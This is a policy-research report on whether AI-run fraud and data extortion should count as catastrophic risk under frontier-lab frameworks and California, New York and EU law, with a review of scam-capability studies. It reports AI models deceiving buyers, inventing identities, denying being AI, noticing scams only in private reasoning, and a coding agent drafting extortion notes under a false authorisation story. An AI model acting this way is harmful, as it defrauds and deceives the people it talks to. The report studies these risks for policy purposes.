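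Stelling and colleagues provide some indirect evidence both for and against the dilution argument. The median company scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. Companies that score this poorly with a short list of risk categories may not be ready for a longer one. But the researchers describe the weaknesses as vague thresholds, undeveloped safeguards against loss of control and a lack of independent oversight, not too many categories. The dilution argument is more convincing as a reason not to give fraud the full treatment that biological weapons receive than as a reason not to test for it.

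### A separate tier below catastrophe

Given that distinction, a developer could compromise by giving fraud its own formal threshold below the catastrophic level. Google DeepMind built such a tier in April 2026, though not for fraud. Its Tracked Capability Levels cover "significant" risks that could appear before a model reaches one of the Critical Capability Levels, which are for severe harm. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind applies proportionate safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. At a critical level, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It has two tracked levels so far, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for models that might evade human control. Google may add others as its threat models develop.

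Under this approach, a developer would test a model's ability to run scams before release and add safeguards if it did well, but would not need to stop developing it. Nor would the developer have to treat romance-baiting scams as comparable to a pandemic.

No one clearly advocates the idea for fraud. The closest support comes from *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's changes by a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The review calls the new tier good practice and urges other companies to consider something similar, but does not discuss fraud. The Frontier Model Forum also favours sorting risks by severity so that companies can allocate resources in proportion, but its scheme leaves anything short of extreme to ordinary risk management, with no formal threshold.

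As a smaller change, OpenAI could keep its criteria and make fraud a Research Category. These categories are for abilities that fail one or more of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI would then commit to developing threat models and tests for fraud and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. This would be weaker than Google's tier, because OpenAI would not have to hold back a model or prove that its safeguards worked.

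A lower tier needs a lower severity bar, and Google has not defined one. The GovAI reviewer noted that the two levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", with no explanation of the boundary between them. A bar for fraud should be easier to define because the harm is largely financial. A developer could, for example, start the lower tier at the Forum's tens of billions of dollars and keep OpenAI's hundreds of billions as the catastrophic level. It would still have to decide over what period to count losses and which losses to attribute to AI.

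Some critics would distrust moving any risk out of the top tier. After OpenAI's decision on persuasion, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were approaching them. How far this concern applies to fraud depends on the company. OpenAI does not currently track fraud, so placing it in a lower tier would increase scrutiny. The same change would probably reduce scrutiny at Meta, which already counts fraud among its catastrophic outcomes.

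## The legal position: fraud counts when one AI-run incident is large enough

California and New York both include some AI-run fraud in their legal definitions of catastrophic risk. Their laws list theft and extortion among the crimes a model might commit unsupervised, with no rule specifically for scams, and set size thresholds that most fraud could not meet.

### The definition in California and New York

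California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to severe harm. The severity bar is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

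- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or that, if a person did it, would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Theft by false pretence means lying to someone to make them hand over property, so romance-baiting easily qualifies. Data extortion qualifies as both a cyberattack and extortion. Property can be intangible, so it should include bank balances and cryptocurrency. The law excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere, but this would do little to protect a developer whose model carried out the scam itself.

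Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. California does not set those thresholds or require developers to test for scams. A developer could probably comply by giving an honest and reasonable explanation of why it thinks a billion-dollar theft by an unsupervised model is too unlikely to need a threshold.

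The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Developers will have to report a critical incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The reports will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and so should know something about how stolen money moves. The office may pass them to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

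### Broader wording that both states dropped

Earlier drafts in California and New York would have covered more fraud. *SB 53* (July 2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes California's draft, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* contains New York's original text.

| | California draft, July 2025 | New York, original text | Final text in both states |
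|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | At least $1 billion in damage to the same rights | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| What counts as one event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | No such limit | "Single incident" |
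| Human involvement | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

The change from rights in money to property probably matters little for scams, but the other changes are significant. A long-running fraud is clearly a "scheme" or a "course of conduct", and a gang that stepped in only occasionally would have met the test of limited intervention.

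In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The committee listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes but didn't explain why the word "scheme" was removed. Lawmakers also excluded falls in share prices from the losses that count towards the $1 billion, and New York adopted the same exclusion. If criminals stole a company's data and its share price collapsed, the ransom would count but the shareholders' losses would not.

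In a statement supporting the original bill, the New York State Senate cited scams originating in Cambodia as one misuse of American AI models, so legislators knew about the problem. Late negotiations produced the final version and also removed independent audits and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. None of this shows that either state meant to exclude fraud. The exclusion may have been a side effect of copying a definition written with other disasters in mind.

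### One network or a thousand gangs

Suppose one criminal launches a network of agents, all running on the same model, and it defrauds 100,001 people of $10,000 each. The total loss is $1,000,010,000, which exceeds the law's $1 billion threshold. The conduct is theft by false pretence, but neither statute defines "incident".

On the narrowest reading, every deception is a separate incident, because each victim hears a different lie and makes a different payment. The largest incident would then be worth $10,000, and no scam against ordinary households could qualify. On a broader reading, the incident is the whole operation, which has one organiser, one system and one method.

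The wording of SB 53 somewhat supports the broader reading. The model must be "engaging in conduct", a phrase that can easily cover repeated acts. The law also treats loss of control of a model as a possible "critical safety incident", and a loss of control could last for weeks. The main evidence against the broader reading is the July draft, which a developer's lawyer could use to argue that the legislature considered covering schemes and decided not to.

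Timing would probably affect the answer too. Most people would call it an incident if the network took all the money in one weekend, but the word would seem strained if it took eighteen months, and romance-baiting is slow. Insurance law has a similar problem when a policy limits payment for each "occurrence". American courts often ask whether the losses had a single cause, which would favour treating the network as one incident, but courts need not read these statutes the same way.

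Now suppose that 1,000 gangs, connected only by their use of the same model, each take a total of $1 million from 100 people. Together, the victims lose as much as before, and the model contributes as much, but each gang's takings are only a thousandth of the severity bar.

To add the 1,000 gangs' thefts together, a court would have to treat the model's release, or a failure of its safeguards, as the incident. That is hard to reconcile with the text, because the definition mentions deployment separately, as something that can contribute to the harm, and the incident is the event in which the model commits the crime. Their thefts therefore almost certainly fall outside the definition.

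Some arrangements fall between these two cases. The gangs might all rent agents from one supplier that runs them on its own servers and takes a share of the money. That would look much more like a single network. Or they might all use the same published trick for getting past the model's safeguards, and so share a cause but not an organiser. The statutes do not settle how to treat either arrangement.

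Oddly, the same loss can be catastrophic or not depending on how the criminals organise themselves, which a developer can't discover by testing a model. But the definition is about foreseeable risk, so a developer should consider what a model could do before anyone has done it. A model that could run the billion-dollar network could presumably also serve the 1,000 gangs, in which case a threshold designed for the network would protect against both.

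This does not hold if something other than the model's ability limits the size of each operation. One network might be unable to launder $1 billion, while 1,000 gangs with their own bank accounts could each launder $1 million. The developer could then reasonably conclude that no single incident would reach the threshold, even though total losses would. American prosecutors sought $15 billion in bitcoin from the founder of one Cambodian scam network, which suggests that a single organisation can handle very large sums, but that network relied on human workers.

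The single-incident rule affects reporting more directly. If the network counted as one incident, the developer would have to report it once it discovered what had happened. It would not have to report the 1,000 gangs, although it might be the only company able to see that they were all using its model. Even with the network, a developer may not know when losses pass $1 billion, because it sees conversations and account activity rather than victims' bank statements.

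OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher severity threshold than these laws but has no single-incident rule. If 200,000 gangs each stole $1 million, the $200 billion total would reach OpenAI's threshold, even though none of the thefts would meet California's definition. The billion-dollar network might meet California's definition but would fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

### Whose supervision counts

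The statutes also do not define "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who launches the network and comes back a month later to collect the money has probably not supervised it, while one who reads daily reports, picks new targets and replaces blocked accounts probably has. A literal reading of the law would therefore cover the first fraud but not the second.

A court could avoid this result by deciding that oversight is "meaningful" only if it might prevent the harm. A criminal who supervises agents in order to steal more would then not be providing meaningful oversight. This reading fits the purpose of a safety law, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "supervision" and makes the word "intervention" nearly redundant.

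The same phrase makes the case of the 1,000 gangs even harder. A gang with 100 victims can easily have someone watch the agents, so a court or regulator would have to examine how each gang worked. Some gangs might leave everything to the agents, while others might approve every payment.

This legal test also differs from a test of end-to-end autonomy. Theft by false pretence is complete when the victim hands over the money, so people could launder it afterwards without necessarily having supervised the theft. A model might therefore meet the legal test without being able to run the whole scheme, and a model that could run the whole scheme might not meet it if the criminal supervised it closely.

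SB 53's clause on autonomous crime appears to cover agents that criminals deliberately deploy, including agents that do exactly what they were told. The law lists evading control separately, and the legislature's findings mention malicious use as well as malfunctions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats autonomous crime as a loss of control, which seems narrower than the text requires.

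OpenAI's summary of the crimes also leaves out the words "including theft by false pretense", which may mean nothing, since theft includes false pretence anyway. Its risk tiers matter more. For loss of control, they are based on how complex a project a model can complete and how well it can evade monitoring, so a model could reach a high tier without OpenAI ever having tested whether it could defraud anyone.

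### Three routes through the European code

The European Union has no dollar figure or single-incident rule for these risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reports that the code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date for full enforcement.

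Signatories must always assess four "systemic" risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Fraud could fall under cyber offence or harmful manipulation, or be identified in this wider search.

Cyber offence is the narrowest route. It concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", so it could include the break-in that begins a data extortion but would not include a romance scam, which requires no hacking.

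Harmful manipulation fits much better. The code's definition covers deliberate attempts to distort what people do or believe, whether the targets are "large populations" or a few powerful individuals, and it names deception among the means. It singles out multi-turn conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence, which describes romance-baiting well. But the code gives harm to democracy and fundamental rights as the likely consequences. Property is a fundamental right in EU law, so theft is not obviously excluded, but the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of politics and discrimination.

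The wider search is the most promising route because the code's examples include risks to "economic security". A developer must compile a list of possible risks and keep those that are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Fraud could meet the last two conditions if losses were large enough. The first condition is harder to meet, since a scam that an older, freely downloadable model could run just as well would not qualify.

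The code would also treat the 1,000 gangs differently than the American statutes would. It covers risks from a model across all its uses, and directs developers to consider the "potential number, capacity, and motivation" of people who might misuse it. Many small gangs are therefore relevant even if they are unconnected. Another factor, whether a few actors could do disproportionate harm, applies better to the single network, but it is only a contributing consideration.

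If a developer identified fraud as a systemic risk, it would have to write scenarios, run evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and reduce any risk it found unacceptable. That is considerably more than California requires. But the developer makes the initial judgement, and it could consider fraud and decide that it doesn't qualify. Evidence from actual use may make that judgement easier to challenge. In July 2026, the Commission's AI Office met signatories to discuss using such evidence in risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

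OpenAI has not used the wider search to add fraud to its published list, which contains only the code's four risks. It also defines harmful manipulation more narrowly than the code, as influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion. It has not developed risk tiers for manipulation and prefers to monitor it after release. The published framework summarizes the one OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version may contain more.

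### Changes that could alter the position

More states are adopting laws of this kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists Illinois alongside California and New York as states that have enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced AI.

Congress could override the American definitions discussed here. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed it in a form that covered safety frameworks, those definitions could lose their force before any court had to decide what counts as a single incident.

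The states could also clarify the rules themselves. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but it has no similar duty to review "catastrophic risk". New York's new office has a wider remit, because its annual reports, which begin in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the law. It could propose adding the words that California dropped, "scheme, or course of conduct", or setting a period over which to add up losses.

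## Whether agents can run romance, investment and payment scams from first contact to payment

All three positions depend partly on how much of a scam an AI agent can already run. Agents can clearly hold the conversations. There is much less evidence that they can win over a stranger who has no reason to reply, or that they can collect and hide the money afterwards. An agent would need to do both to run a scam from start to finish on its own.

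### The three stages of romance-baiting

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed five victims as well as the 145 insiders, divide romance-baiting into contact, trust-building and extraction. Low-level workers make contact by messaging large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop unpromising targets early. Workers of the same rank then build trust over weeks or months by messaging the victim every day, posing as someone attractive and successful. They bring up investing only gradually.

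Once the victim trusts this character, the worker must hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who brings the victim onto a fake investment platform, often allows a small withdrawal to make it look genuine, and then presses for larger deposits. When the victim asks for the money back, the gang invents fees and technical faults to extract more. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

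In one Myanmar division, 87% of the staff did conversational work, but this doesn't show how much of the scam AI could complete, because the other 13% include the people who take the money. Insiders consistently described this last stage as too important to leave to software. It is also short, so automating it would save little labour, while one mistake could waste weeks of grooming. A gang might therefore replace most of its staff with AI without having AI run the whole scam.

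### A week of messages with 22 people

To test whether a model could build trust, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, with added software to keep track of earlier days and make its messages look like casual texting. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

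Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did what the agent asked and 18% did what the human asked. They also trusted the agent more. If there were no real difference in trust, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The agent also scored higher on how reliable it seemed, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

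Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but the agent usually allayed their suspicions and even recovered after forgetting someone's name. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but it could also mean that people can spot an agent once they have a reason to look for one.

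The sample was very small, with about ten people obeying the agent and four obeying the human. Everyone met both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the agent, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, the p-value is about 0.18, which is weak evidence of any difference. The requests also differed, as the agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app.

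The human partners were also not real scammers, who have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can build trust with people who don't know it is an AI, but it doesn't show that agents are better at this than the workers they might replace.

Because the volunteers had agreed to keep talking, the trial left out the stage where a scam is most likely to fail, when most strangers ignore the message or stop replying. It was also too short to show whether an agent can keep up a character for months, and it didn't test whether an agent can get victims to pay. The volunteers were asked to install a free app, which resembles a real step in a scam because scammers do persuade victims to install fake investment apps. But sending one's savings to a stranger's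 platform is a much bigger decision.

### Conversations that look harmless

The same researchers tested whether safety filters would detect a romance-baiting scam. They generated 250 week-long dialogues covering contact and trust-building, had experts check a sample for realism, and ran the dialogues through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them and the others flagged 2% or less. Every flag turned out to be a mistake, such as a friendly joke about awkwardness labelled as harassment, so none of the tools detected a scam.

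Meta's tool could recognise other kinds of fraud, flagging 97.6% of dialogues from fake tax demands, which contain threats and urgent requests for money. The romance-baiting dialogues contained neither, because they stopped before the scammer asked for money. If a gang uses a model only to befriend people and has humans ask for the money, the model's developer may never see an incriminating message.

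A developer could still look for patterns across an account, such as one customer courting hundreds of people, which these filters were not designed to find. Victims also can't rely on asking whether they are talking to an AI. The researchers gave three commercial models the agent's instructions and asked each one that question 100 times, and every reply was a denial.

### Ten models and a free patio set

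*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested newer models on a much quicker scam, in which a seller on a site such as Facebook Marketplace offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, instructed ten current models to play the seller and get the buyer to send $70, or half of it first if the buyer hesitated. The instructions contained no tricks for getting past safeguards. Squire wanted to know whether models would run a known scam at all, while persuasion tests such as OpenAI's MakeMePay measure how well one model can persuade another to give it money.

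Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, for a total of 1,200 across all models. The credulous buyer only needed to know where to send the money, while the "progressive" buyer also wanted a delivery date and terms that didn't change. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but would accept a reassurance such as a split payment. The guarded buyer would not pay without some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again.

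The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%, usually by the third turn. The models varied widely.

| Model (120 conversations each) | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid although the seller had recognised a scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 13 | 29 |
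| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 0 | Reasoning not readable |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 65 |
| Muse Spark (open version) | 58 | 1 | 55 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 7 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Grok was the only model that always refused. Opus rarely refused, but it usually agreed to take the money on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. In conversations where the seller neither refused nor warned the buyer, the first three types of buyer paid 87% to 92% of the time, and the guarded buyer paid 21% of the time. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often overcame the guarded buyer's caution by inventing an identity. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

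In 472 conversations, the seller's messages or recorded reasoning showed that it recognised a possible scam. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these and paid in the other 133. In all but three of the 133, the seller showed this recognition only in its private reasoning, which the buyer couldn't see. In one of them, Sonnet concluded that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Squire interprets this as the models judging their own honesty when they should have been considering the buyer's risk.

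But the instructions left out that the furniture didn't exist and that the seller would keep the fee. A model could have read them as describing a pushy but honest seller. If so, the 133 cases are weaker evidence that models will knowingly steal, and stronger evidence that a criminal can get their help by leaving out such facts.

The 61% is not an estimate of how many people would pay. The same model played both seller and buyer, so a high score could come from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Training a model to be more suspicious would make it harder to fool as a buyer, and it would then look safer as a seller than it was. Squire suggests using one fixed model as the buyer in future tests.

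The buyers also knew they were in a simulation and had instructions about what should persuade them. The cautious buyer's instructions listed a split payment as sufficient, and the seller's instructions included offering one, which almost guaranteed a high payment rate. When Muse, as the seller, broke off the sale to warn the buyer, the buyer, also played by Muse, sometimes dismissed the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions, a mistake people would be unlikely to make. In three conversations, the seller then returned to its pitch and the buyer paid.

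The cost result is more robust. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. If each victim lost $35, a scammer could cover the cost of the models even if only one buyer in 2,000 paid. This supports the argument that automation makes small sums worth stealing. The scammer would still need marketplace accounts that stayed open and somewhere to receive the money, and Squire tested neither.

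### Scams by telephone

An agent running a phone scam has to understand speech, answer promptly and sometimes operate a website during the call. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a web browser and had it attempt five scams five times each. A researcher played a credulous victim who gave up passwords and security codes when asked. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts overall, with success rates from 20% for a bank transfer to 60% for breaking into an email account. A successful call cost less than 75 cents on average.

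The agent took 26 actions and about three minutes to complete the bank transfer on Bank of America's real website, and the researchers confirmed that the money had moved. This came closer to theft than either the WhatsApp trial or Squire's simulation. But the 20% success rate represents one success in five attempts, with a victim who cooperated throughout. The agents' problems were mostly practical, such as mishearing a password or getting lost on a complicated page. Models have since become much better at operating websites, so current agents could probably succeed much more often.

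In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could persuade people to reveal confidential information over the phone. It called 240 people who had been recruited to play employees of an invented company. Overall, 52% revealed the information, including 77% of those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% of those who had received the most explicit warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The participants were guarding fictional secrets, so they had less reason to be cautious than people protecting their own savings, but the study is still better evidence of persuasion than any test in which a program plays the victim.

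*ScamAgents* describes one such test, with 300 text dialogues in which three models tried to complete a four-step phone scam. The simulated victims were simple programs that acted compliant, sceptical or cautious. The agent completed all four steps in 43% to 74% of runs, depending on the model and the type of scam. These percentages should be treated as approximate, because some of them, such as 59%, are impossible with the reported 20 runs for each combination of model and scam type. Human raters scored the agent's transcripts at 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 3.9 for transcripts of real scam calls. The raters only read the transcripts, so the comparison doesn't test whether the agent would sound convincing on the phone.

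### AI inside the scam compounds

Scam gangs use AI every day, mostly to help their workers. Between late 2024 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about this, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, improve the tone and draft replies, largely by copying and pasting. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious experiments, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. The researchers heard of gangs automating first contact, but not of any gang automating all of trust-building or an entire scam. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports that a Kenyan man held captive for four months in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, also described ChatGPT being used there.

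Other companies have built AI into software that suits scammers. In *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the security nonprofit C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that workers had used in Myanmar and the Philippines. One, 007TG, could send automatic replies across 15 messaging platforms and track victims as workers passed them along. The other translated more than 100 languages and included a chatbot that could help a worker pose as an expert in some profession. Di Girolamo analysed the tools' code and marketing, which show what the tools could do but not how often workers let them reply unaided. 007TG also included a program that monitored employees' screens and working hours, which a gang would have little need for if agents did the work.

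The Associated Press, which collaborated on the research, found a worker who used such software to target some 50,000 people in a month. Traffickers had taken the worker, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and chatted with more than 100 people at a time, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). Most of those contacts can't have become relationships, but in terms of the *H/h* calculation, AI had reduced the hours of work per target to almost nothing. A threshold that required full autonomy would miss this because a person was still at the keyboard.

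Four scam networks with links to 007TG received at least $75 million, according to the AI Incident Database's *Pig-butchering scammers*, but there is no evidence of how much of this was due to its software. 007TG closed in December 2025, blaming hackers. Scammers continued to use such tools. An investigator from TD Bank demonstrated their translation software and reply engines at a security conference in 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*. OpenAI said it had programmes to disrupt scammers and had banned three accounts because of information from the Associated Press, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

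People still do much of the work in these scams. *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, November 2025) described trafficked staff texting "hello" over and over for 16 hours a day. At a compound for 10,000 workers on the Thai-Cambodian border, reporters found written scripts and a 24-page character sketch of an invented woman (OPB, *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border*, 2026). Independent criminals also seem to rely on human work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of crime forums, found people experimenting with AI in romance fraud and cryptocurrency scams, but many of the money-making methods they discussed were still laborious for humans to carry out.

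Video calls may be especially hard to automate. Gressel and colleagues found that gangs routinely used face-swapping software for short calls, but this software still needs a person behind the altered face. Le (2026) reports in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* that, as recently as late October 2026, a Telegram advertisement offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a "model" to work night shifts in Pakistan. A Cambodian security analyst who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements told Le that they typically recruit attractive women for video calls in romance scams. Gangs would have little reason to pay that much if software could do the job as well.

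Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that automation had been slow because trafficked labour cost less than access to the models. That may be changing. If a month-long romance scam took 1,000 replies, and each reply cost as much as one of Squire's whole conversations, the total would be about $15, though a long chat history could raise it. A typical victim loses far more than that. But a worker who handles 100 people at once also costs little per victim, so a gang that already has captive workers might not save enough to justify replacing them.

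The field evidence may also understate automation. Investigators learn about scams from escaped workers, abandoned offices and job advertisements, which all exist because people do the work. A small group that ran everything through agents would leave far fewer witnesses. The lack of reports of full automation is therefore good evidence that the large compounds haven't fully automated, but weaker evidence that nobody has.

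### Collecting the money

Much less is known about whether agents can collect and launder the money. In Squire's simulation, a payment was only a marker in the text. In the voice experiment, the researchers supplied the victim and the destination for the transfer. No agent had to obtain an account that would accept stolen money, empty it before the bank intervened and replace it afterwards.

Scammers often use mule accounts, which belong to other people who may not know they are helping criminals. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) treats these accounts as a limited stock that is costly to replace. It models a contest between scammers' agents and decoy agents, which pose as victims to learn the account details and report them. A scammer who trusts a decoy may lose an account, and in the model scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make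 up a large enough share of apparent victims. The result is theoretical, but it illustrates how more conversations could use up accounts faster without a matching increase in theft.

AI helps with some of this work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found forum users discussing how to get fake social media accounts past identity checks. A United Nations brief on organised crime in Southeast Asia listed synthetic identities and mule accounts among the gangs' tools, according to TechRepublic's *Southeast Asia Scam Compounds Turn AI Into a Cybersecurity Threat*. Neither source describes an agent managing the accounts and laundering the proceeds by itself, an ability Meta's framework gives as an example for Cyber 3.

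The table sets out the evidence for each stage.

| Stage | Shown with people | Shown in simulation | Seen in the wild | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | AI phone calls to volunteers who had agreed to take part (Figueiredo and colleagues) | Little, since Squire's buyers wrote first | Some automated greetings and bulk messaging (Gressel and colleagues; Di Girolamo) | An agent choosing strangers and winning them over unaided |
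| Building trust | Seven days of text messages with 22 volunteers (Gressel and colleagues) | Phone scripts tried on programmed victims (*ScamAgents*) | AI translation and drafted replies, with workers in charge | A relationship lasting months, or convincing live video without a person |
| Persuading the victim to pay | Only substitutes: installing a harmless app or revealing fictional secrets | Advance payment in 61% of conversations between models (Squire) | Senior staff take over in romance-baiting (Gressel and colleagues) | A real person sending their own money to an unaided agent |
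| Collecting and moving the money | Nothing | One bank transfer in five attempts, with a researcher as the victim (Fang and colleagues) | Human launderers; discussion of passing identity checks on fake accounts (*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*) | An agent obtaining accounts, replacing them and laundering the proceeds |
| The whole scheme | Nothing | Nothing | No reports from insiders (Gressel and colleagues) | End-to-end autonomy |

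## Whether agents can run data extortion through to collecting the money

The cyber thresholds already cover the break-in that begins a data extortion, but not the later work of valuing the stolen files, setting a demand, threatening the victim, bargaining and collecting the payment. A threshold for fraud and extortion would therefore add something only if AI also took over this later work, or if gangs used AI for it without needing AI to break in.

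Skilled labour limits both the break-ins and the negotiations in data extortion, according to *AI-orchestrated cyberattacks*, an article from the security vendor ThreatDown. If AI replaces only the hackers, negotiation may become the bottleneck. Suppose a gang has 100 hours a week for dealing with victims and each victim takes 20, so it can handle five a week. If AI raises break-ins from four a week to 40, the gang can negotiate with only one more victim. If AI also cuts the work per victim to two hours, the gang can pursue all 40. Even without faster negotiation, the extra break-ins would help the gang because it could pick the five richest victims. The other 35 would still have had their data stolen.

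### Seventeen organisations and one operator

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, both to steal data and to extort the victims. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware does. Ransom demands were usually $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, and occasionally more.

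Claude chose which data to take and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It wrote each victim a ransom note with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours and penalties for delay. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the same files, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data or threatening people named in it.

The operator set the aims, supplied access details and gave Claude a file listing preferred methods and target priorities. The file also contained a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic considers the file only a guide because Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions. It concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team.

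That conclusion is better supported for the break-ins and ransom notes than for what followed. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid, or that Claude answered a victim. Each note included a contact address, so somebody had to read any replies. Victims may have paid without Anthropic seeing it, but the case doesn't show that Claude could bargain with them or collect the money.

The sums were also small for a catastrophic risk. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. At that rate, the operator would have needed more than 2,000 paying victims to exceed the threshold.

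Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier to detect this kind of activity, so the specific defence came only after the attacks.

### A record of 289 incidents

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset built by the security writer Daniel Miessler, is a broader record. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 operations since January 2023 in which attackers had used AI or were credibly suspected of it. The AI ran 25 of these on its own, ran 67 semi-autonomously, and assisted a person in the other 197.

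| Year | Reported incidents | AI ran the attack, alone or semi-autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

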